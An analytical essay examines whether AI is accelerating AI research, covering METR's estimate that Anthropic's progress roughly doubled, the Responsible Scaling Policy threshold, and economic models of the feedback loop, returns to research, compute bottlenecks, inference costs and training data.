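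Choosing the right experiments may also become more valuable as the rest of research takes less labour. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 10 of them produce useful results. A model that instantly writes the code for all 100 saves a lot of labour, but the team still gets 10 useful results. A researcher who picked better experiments could get 20 from the same chips.

Direct evidence about models' judgement is thin and mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI weak at both judgement and execution. Anthropic's test of next steps found improvement, but only on small decisions inside investigations that people had started. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting research strategy, the two most demanding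 kinds of work on their list.

Noahpinion also relays an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have suddenly become very good at. He argues that in both fields a persistent worker can make many easy gains that nobody has got round to. This supports Anthropic's view that progress is mostly incremental. The comparison is weaker for checking results, because a computer can check a formal proof far more easily than a developer can test a new training method.

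METR's November findings are more useful here because they concern a real developer. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions, Infobae reports. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". The pace of research may nevertheless have roughly doubled while people made the main choices, but relying on people for those choices could still prevent a tenfold increase.

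More data may not settle the dispute. Toner and colleagues point out that the tasks AI has automated so far may be unusually easy to define and assess. If so, rapid progress on them only means that research sooner reaches the tasks AI can't do. Those who expect fast progress can answer that every earlier obstacle looked permanent until a model overcame it.

### Has progress doubled?

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic checks each new model for "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress.

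In April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card addressed the possibility that progress had already sped up. Anthropic argued in part that even if AI had caused this, earlier models would be responsible, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research called this reasoning backwards because, if less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, a more capable one should cause a larger one. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold and "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

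The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling. Anthropic based this on its estimate of at least 1.5x for the rise in its capability scores, which neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. A sustained doubling would also be hard to show when the faster trend was less than a year old.

Naam, writing in the same month, saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. This was reasonable given only the public models, whose record, as thezvi points out, could look like one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR's November analysis included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which made the acceleration much harder to dismiss.

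METR estimated a doubling overall, though Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR's team. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of the same question.

The answer may depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8x, just short of double. Across METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, the same 80 per cent would mean AI alone had raised the pace to between about 1.2x and 2.6x.

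## Testing whether the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI alone had doubled the pace of progress, that could be a one-off gain. To find out whether progress would keep accelerating by itself, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback from AI capability to AI research has to be, then estimate how strong it is. In September 2026, they roughly estimated that the feedback was a little over half as strong as it needed to be, and getting stronger.

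### When ideas get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the Jones model, the speed of improvement depends on how much research people do and how good the technology already is:

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is the level of the technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency.
- *Ȧ* ("A-dot") is the amount by which *A* rises in a year.
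- *L* is research labour.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the improvement. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The percentage growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A*, equals *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve. A company with a fixed staff would then slow down as its technology improved, and it would have to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

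Much of the economy seems to work this way. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses data in which American research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity rose by only 1.41 per cent a year. AI has improved far faster. The compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But AI developers were also adding staff and chips very quickly during those years, so the fall doesn't show what they could have done without the extra resources.

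### Adding the loop

The original model does not include a technology that does research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, *C*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, *T*. Capability then helps produce the next improvement.

A gain in efficiency now affects later progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it makes the models better at finding it. If ε(*X*, *Y*) stands for the elasticity of *X* with respect to *Y*, the percentage change in *X* when *Y* rises by 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself when:

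ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

The first term is the direct effect, which equals 1 − β in the Jones model. The other two make up the loop through capability. They are multiplied because efficiency affects capability, which in turn affects improvement. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency brings 2 per cent more capability, and each extra 1 per cent of capability brings 0.3 per cent more improvement, the loop has a strength of 0.6.

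The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is *Ȧ* divided by *A*. If *A* rises by 1 per cent and *Ȧ* rises by only 0.7 per cent, the growth rate falls. The table shows how long efficiency takes to double when staff and compute stay fixed and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 78 | Fizzling out |
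| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Fizzling out doesn't mean that progress stops. Efficiency in the top row still doubles ten times, but it takes about 30 years.

Burtsev (2026) independently derived a closely related threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His "recursive reproduction number" is much like an epidemic's reproduction number, with improvements in place of infections. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvement larger than itself. In his basic model, extra chips or researchers speed up progress without changing this number. A developer could therefore be improving very fast while below the threshold, or pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration.

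### Three numbers to estimate

Nobody has measured how strongly capability affects algorithmic improvement. To get closer to data that exist, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute into a single quantity, research effort (*R*). Capability raises research effort, and research effort produces improvements. Substituting this into the condition, moving the direct effect to the other side and dividing by what is left gives:

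[ε(*Ȧ*, *R*) ÷ (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*))] × ε(*R*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

In words, the return to research, times the response of research effort to capability, times the response of capability to efficiency, must exceed 1. (This assumes that the direct effect is below 1. If it were above 1, progress would accelerate without any help from AI.)

Economists usually call the return to research *r*, which equals λ ÷ β in the Jones model. Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

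If progress is steady, *r* can also be calculated from two growth rates. Growth stays constant only if extra research effort exactly makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the American economy, that is 1.41 divided by 5.15, or about 0.27.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year, basing the figure for effort on the roughly threefold annual growth in developers' staff and chips.

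The calculation uses 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. This figure comes from the slope of a line relating models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to their training compute. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, and the calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong that response would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

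They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point, which gives a product of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

Following a single improvement shows what this number means. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, which raise research effort by 0.59 per cent. The extra effort in time raises efficiency by a further 0.59 per cent, which leads to another gain of 0.34 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 2.4 per cent.

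Even feedback below the threshold can speed up progress a lot. In the model, if outside inputs keep growing at the same rate and the loop stays at 0.59, long-run progress will be about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the loop. The roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback that is well short of sustaining itself.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they are.

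| | Estimate | Value that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | 1.7 |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | 9% | 15% |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | 11 |

The 6.5 and the 9 per cent depend on the units of Epoch AI's index. If Epoch AI rescaled the index to double the number of points between models, they would become 13 and about 4.5 per cent, but the answer would stay the same.

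### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period between these models, and they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview as their figure for the end. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

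The 9 per cent is a high estimate, because the 4x is probably an overestimate and describes people's output, not research effort as a whole. If labour has a weight of one third, the 4x becomes 1.6x, or about 3 per cent per point, and the product falls from 0.59 to 0.19. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55, the product is about 0.32. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

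The same concerns apply to the 12x figure from October's informal polls. Taken at face value, it would pass the threshold if the models in use were less than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 was 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. If labour's weight is one third, even 12x over 16 points gives a product of only about 0.35.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response without asking staff. If a developer divides its research budget efficiently, the response equals the share it spends on running AI models for research, multiplied by a factor for the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Older estimates put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, a developer would have to spend at least half its research budget on running models to reach the threshold. Even the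 response of 9 per cent would require 30 to 60 per cent of the budget. No developer has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think developers probably still spend little on running models compared with staff and experiments. This suggests that the current feedback is weaker than 0.59, although the factor comes from combining two separate studies of earlier models.

The feedback could also be stronger than it looks, because the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on what the latest models add. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made staff only 1.2 times as productive and the other 8 accounted for the rest of the 4x. The recent gain would then be 16 per cent per point, just above the threshold.

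Cunningham and colleagues do think the gain per point is rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave no starting figure, but the share can't have started above 1 per cent. A company is unlikely to expand this use so quickly unless it thinks the models are becoming more valuable for research.

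Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Earlier estimates of the return to research

A return of 1.7 would be enough to change the answer, and some published estimates are that high. The right-hand column of the table combines each estimate with the other two numbers from the calibration.

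| | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Stockfish chess program, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| AI developers, Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 0.59 |
| Three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.70 to 1.1 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the software estimates of Erdil and colleagues as about 1.25. Chan and colleagues rely on the 2025 estimates by Ho and Whitfill in the bottom row. Across the three fields, the 90 per cent ranges go as low as 0.4 and as high as 3.2. Only the range for language models, which starts at 1.07, lies entirely above 1.

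In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put the return above 1. They infer that AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

This is consistent with the calibration because full automation changes the other two numbers. In the simplest version, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency lets a company run 1 per cent more automated researchers on the same chips. Research effort then rises one for one with efficiency, so the second and third numbers multiply to 1, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put that product at 0.59 for a company that still depends on people. A return of 1.3 would therefore be enough for acceleration at a fully automated company, but not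 at a company today.

However, running more researchers requires models that are cheaper to run, and the estimates of *r* measure how much cheaper models have become to train. Developers can turn cheaper training into more capable models, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a one-for-one relationship, which they admit is questionable. They note that this assumption could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

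The estimates also rest on less data than their number suggests. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say that *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* and Eth and Davidson's paper both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and their results for these fields depended on how they counted researchers.

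The chess example also shows a weakness in the method behind the calibration. Stockfish became 55 per cent more efficient a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 per cent a year. Dividing the efficiency growth rate by the test growth rate gives a return of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the full record gives 0.83, on the other side of the threshold for full automation. The simple division works only when growth is steady, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. On the American productivity data, where growth was smoother, the two methods nearly agree.

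Progress at AI developers may no longer be steady either. If Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025, its recent growth rates can't be used this way. Cunningham and colleagues use figures from before the change, and they list measurement of the return during an acceleration as future work.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ enough to reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list five estimates from several research groups. The table shows the recalculated return to research for each, assuming research effort triples every year.

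| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5x | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Pretraining | 3x | 1 | 0.59 |
| All stages of training | 3.5x | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| All stages of training | 10x | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Only the highest estimate, which Ho published in February 2026, passes the threshold. Much of the disagreement is over what to include. An estimate that covers only pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning and better tools, which have produced much of the recent progress. But estimates for all stages of training depend on how much compute developers used, which has been uncertain since 2024.

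Eth and Davidson had to make a similar choice. One analysis found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running one halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They used 6 months for both. Using 6 months instead of 8 raises the return to research by a third, and going from 14 months to 5 nearly triples it.

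Progress also varies widely between kinds of software. In the studies that Eth and Davidson collected, training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition and every 4 months for the board game Go. In a broader survey, nearly half of algorithm families had barely improved in decades.

Counting researchers is just as difficult. Frontier developers' total staff has grown two- to threefold a year, but that total includes salespeople and lawyers. This uncertainty matters less for the calibration, because compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and has more weight. With a labour weight of one third, the return is 1.07 if the number of researchers doubles every year and 0.95 if it triples.

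How broadly researchers are counted matters much more for estimates that count only people. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow count grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from so few researchers. If efficiency and the number of specialists both triple every year, the return is 1. If the work instead depends on a wider community that grows by half each year, the return is 2.7. Developers use ideas from academic research, but nobody knows how much of that research to count.

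### Loops the calibration leaves out

The calibration covers only the feedback loop through training efficiency. Models can also make themselves cheaper to run, so a developer can run more of them on research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push a developer past the threshold even if the first would not do so alone.

They think the feedback is weak at present. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up NanoGPT's training. The first gains were cheap, but progress had roughly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed. If agents run out of ideas that quickly, being able to afford more agents doesn't help much.

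In another feedback loop, more capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which developers use to build still more capable models. The calibration excludes this loop by holding compute fixed. A developer could therefore accelerate for years without meeting the condition, as long as customers and investors kept paying.

Improvements also spread between companies, and Burtsev shows that this can sustain an acceleration even when no single developer passes the threshold. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each improvement at either of two developers leads to 0.6 of its own size in further improvement at that company and 0.5 at its competitor. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so their combined progress would accelerate. A calibration based only on Anthropic's staff and models could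 miss this effect.

The condition also describes only the present moment. Burtsev expects feedback to weaken as researchers exhaust a given approach, so a real acceleration could stall until someone found a new one. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It could happen if AI rapidly improved one part of training and another part became the limit. They also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Narrow capabilities could satisfy the condition and keep accelerating while the pace of progress elsewhere barely changed.

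### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations treat algorithmic efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, so doubling a method's efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of past progress does not fit this assumption. Their estimates are the two lowest in the table of rates, and the gap between them means that the same years of research helped frontier models much more than small ones. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute.

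Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the developer doesn't have the chips to use the better algorithms. While compute is growing quickly, this limit would be hard to notice, and all the progress would seem to come from the researchers' work.

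If the real relationship is anything like this, past data overstate what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this bias would make existing estimates of the return too high, but they also give reasons the estimates could be too low, mainly that most ignore improvements made after pretraining.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were buying more chips every year and had no reason to look for other methods. A developer that couldn't get more chips, or an AI system told to improve itself using only the chips it had, might find methods that make much better use of small training runs, as academic researchers with little compute already do to some extent. Past data can't show how well that would work, because no frontier developer has yet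 had to try.

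## Checking whether compute or data holds the feedback back

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. A change to a training method can seem sensible and still have no effect, and the usual way to find out is to train a model with it. A developer that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips among them.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives one of the clearest statements of this objection, though it mostly rejects it. The argument is that researchers can waste less computing power on bad experiments, but once they have cut out the waste, a fixed stock of chips allows only so many good ones. Because ideas get harder to find, each improvement then takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

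### How much extra labour can do

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress.
- *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour. *Y*, *K* and *L* all equal 1 today.
- α (alpha) is the weight of compute.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

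If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and no amount of one can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes, and labour alone can keep speeding up progress. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the weighted product used earlier to convert a labour speed-up into a research speed-up.

If the stock of chips is fixed and ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. With ρ = −1, they would at most double its speed.

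| ρ | Pace with 2 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, used a ρ of about −0.4, the value for labour and capital implied by Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing. They argued that this would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold, though they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. According to Forethought, estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit anywhere from about 2 to 100.

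The limit also depends on α, which Forethought sets at one half throughout. If salaries make up only a third of research costs, as estimated in an earlier section, compute should have a weight of two thirds. The limit at ρ = −0.2 then falls from 32 to 7.6.

### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Forethought thinks the true ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It distrusts the economic estimates partly because they come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. In the table, all four values of ρ predict almost the same pace when labour doubles, so a small error in the data could change the estimated limit from 6 to 32. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to adapt their work to a new mix of inputs. AI researchers that think quickly might do this in days or weeks.

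The factory estimates also account for extra workers, but not for smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because a better researcher learns more from each experiment and so needs fewer chips.

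Judging by its conclusion, Forethought relies most on its view that a limit below 10 is implausible. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few such opportunities. But this view is an informed guess about the quantity in dispute, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the limit is low.

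It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could provide the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a chip shortage would hardly be noticeable early in such an acceleration but could well stop it later.

### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how readily AI developers substitute between labour and compute. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

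Their method relies on changes in prices. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' time. Developers should have bought far more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, and kept a similar mix if it can't. Whitfill and Wu measure the response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. It is related to ρ by σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

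The first calculation used raw compute and gave a σ of 2.58. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean there is no speed limit.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest models. They calculated this by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. (If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough, a developer can run a thousand times as many.) This time, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

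The growing scale of frontier models explains the contradiction. If the price of computing halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at 1 per cent of the frontier scale costs five times as much. In both versions, developers shifted their spending from staff towards compute. In the first, they were switching to the input that was getting cheaper. In the second, they kept paying for an input that was getting more expensive, as companies do when they can't manage without it.

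Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first is based on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer.

The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. (The estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year would make research compute nine times training compute, although the two sources may define training differently.) If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates of σ would still hold. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The data would then contain no variation in the input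 that is supposed to be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and a stronger conclusion seems hard to justify.

### Whether experiments get cheaper too

Whitfill and Wu also work out when progress would accelerate by itself at a company whose AI can fully replace its researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, it accelerates when the return to research is above 1. If ρ is 0, the return multiplied by the weight of labour must be above 1. If labour and compute are complements, acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as technology improves, and in that case a fixed human staff could have started the acceleration without AI.

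In the middle case, a labour weight of one third divides every published estimate of returns by three. Ho and Whitfill's figures of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, which seemed high enough for acceleration under full automation, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. With Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55, the original figures fall to between 0.7 and 1.0.

This correction assumes that better algorithms give a developer more AI researchers but no more experiments. Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought paper that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If a method needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability.

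An alternative model holds the number of chips constant and lets better algorithms increase both labour and experiments. In the table, labour has a weight of one third in research effort and experiments have a weight of two thirds. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency lets the company run 1 per cent more AI researchers.

| Extra experiments from a 1% gain in efficiency | Rise in research effort | Return to research needed for acceleration |
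|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.67% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the threefold correction disappears. It would disappear even if ρ were strongly negative, because a scarce input only holds progress back if it grows more slowly than the other one. Much of the argument about ρ therefore becomes a question of how much less compute experiments need when algorithms improve, which nobody has measured. The other unknown in the model is how much more work the AI researchers can do after each improvement, and there is no historical comparison for that because no earlier technology did its own research.

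A developer that wants ever more capable models might benefit little from experiments that need less compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the gains from better algorithms cancel out because they improve the training run and the experiment in the same proportion. Before attempting a larger jump in capability, the developer could still spend some time reducing the compute that models of today's capability need, which would give it more AI researchers.

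Forethought replies that frontier-scale experiments can't be so important, because the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down. This is a good argument that such experiments aren't indispensable, but it is weaker evidence about a future with fixed hardware, since developers were adding staff and chips throughout those years, which may have made up for running fewer of these experiments. Davidson has lowered his estimate of the return to research for a related reason. Each new scale of hardware may have given researchers new easy discoveries, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales.

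### Agents and experiments share the chips

AI researchers run on inference compute, and a chip that is running an agent can't be used for experiments. The substitution formula leaves out the chips these researchers take up.

Suppose agents do all of a company's research labour, which again has a weight of one third, and the company gives them 10 per cent of its research chips. Raising their share to a third, the best possible split, would speed up research by 22 per cent. Raising it to 60 per cent would make research 13 per cent slower than at the best split, because the agents would have more ideas than the remaining chips could test.

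Agents are already expensive. At the daily rates that OpenAI (2026) reported for mid-August, 250 working days of usage would cost at least $150,000 for its median researcher and $1.75 million for one at the 90th percentile. More and more of the company's researchers also run four or more agents at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

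Redwood Research argues that the cost of inference won't prevent automation. Current frontier models cost roughly 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks that they complete about half the time, and that share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. Even after paying for every failed attempt, a developer would spend about 6 per cent of what a person charges for each success, plus the cost of checking. This is strong evidence that an agent justifies the chips it uses when it replaces a person. But once agents have replaced the people, a developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running another agent and running another experiment, and the price of human labour no longer affects that choice.

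Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats inference separately in a model of automated research. In this model, AI can improve research through greater capability, which lets it do a larger share of the tasks, or through greater efficiency, which gets more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

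A hypothetical company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run agents that do the work of 900 more. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the agents do those and the people do the rest. If a new model can do 95 per cent but its agents are no more efficient, the company gains nothing, because it still has only 1,000 researchers' worth of labour to spread over the same work. More efficient agents wouldn't be enough by themselves either, because the company would still have to wait for people to do the tasks that only they can do, such as the human review discussed earlier.

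Self-sustaining acceleration in this model therefore requires the returns for capability and efficiency to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22), using the growth in METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks METR tests. The estimated return for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain.

Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an acceleration, because it only shows how often the conditions hold across the range of published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also mattered more than all the other inputs together. No acceleration occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest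 efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

Even the 1.07 may be too high. It compares efficiency gains with growth in staff numbers, which Tadepalli puts at about 2.4-fold a year. If research effort, including chips, grew threefold, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 0.84. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so a developer could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still run out of chips for experiments.

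### Data for skills that are hard to check

A successor model also needs training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, much of what looks like better algorithms is better training data, and a developer could not keep improving its models just by rewriting its code. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, which found instead that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, so data need not run short.

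Whether data limits the feedback depends partly on the kind of data. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-off boost, because a developer can remove the low-quality text only once. Reinforcement learning tasks are easier to keep producing, and AI can help build them, provided something can reliably score the attempts.

Scoring an attempt at research judgement may require an experiment. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 1,000 decisions about training methods, with 16 attempts at each, and testing one attempt takes 100 chips for a day. The scoring alone would take 1.6 million chip-days, or 16 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Scoring an attempt at a coding task, by contrast, might take only seconds of computing. For skills like research judgement, a shortage of data is partly a shortage of compute. A developer could use fewer chips by drawing on records of its past experiments,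 but those only cover the options people chose to try.

Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to favour skills that are easy to check, such as software development, games and mathematics. The feedback depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, so a lack of data on legal negotiation wouldn't slow it down, but a lack of data on choosing research directions might, if that skill is needed to find the next big improvement. Almost nothing is public about how much developers spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether developers are paying more for each new improvement.

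### An experiment on labour and compute

Ordinary company records can't easily separate these limits, because developers add agents and chips at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomised amounts of labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose two cheaper alternatives. A developer could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

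The survey would probably tell us little. Managers may misjudge these effects as badly as staff misjudge their own speed-ups, and even perfect answers would not settle the main question. With equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if there is no speed limit and 1.40 times as fast if the limit is 32. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast without a limit and 6 times as fast with it, a difference an experiment could detect. A company could run that experiment by giving a team 100 times as many agents, though it could not add that many people.

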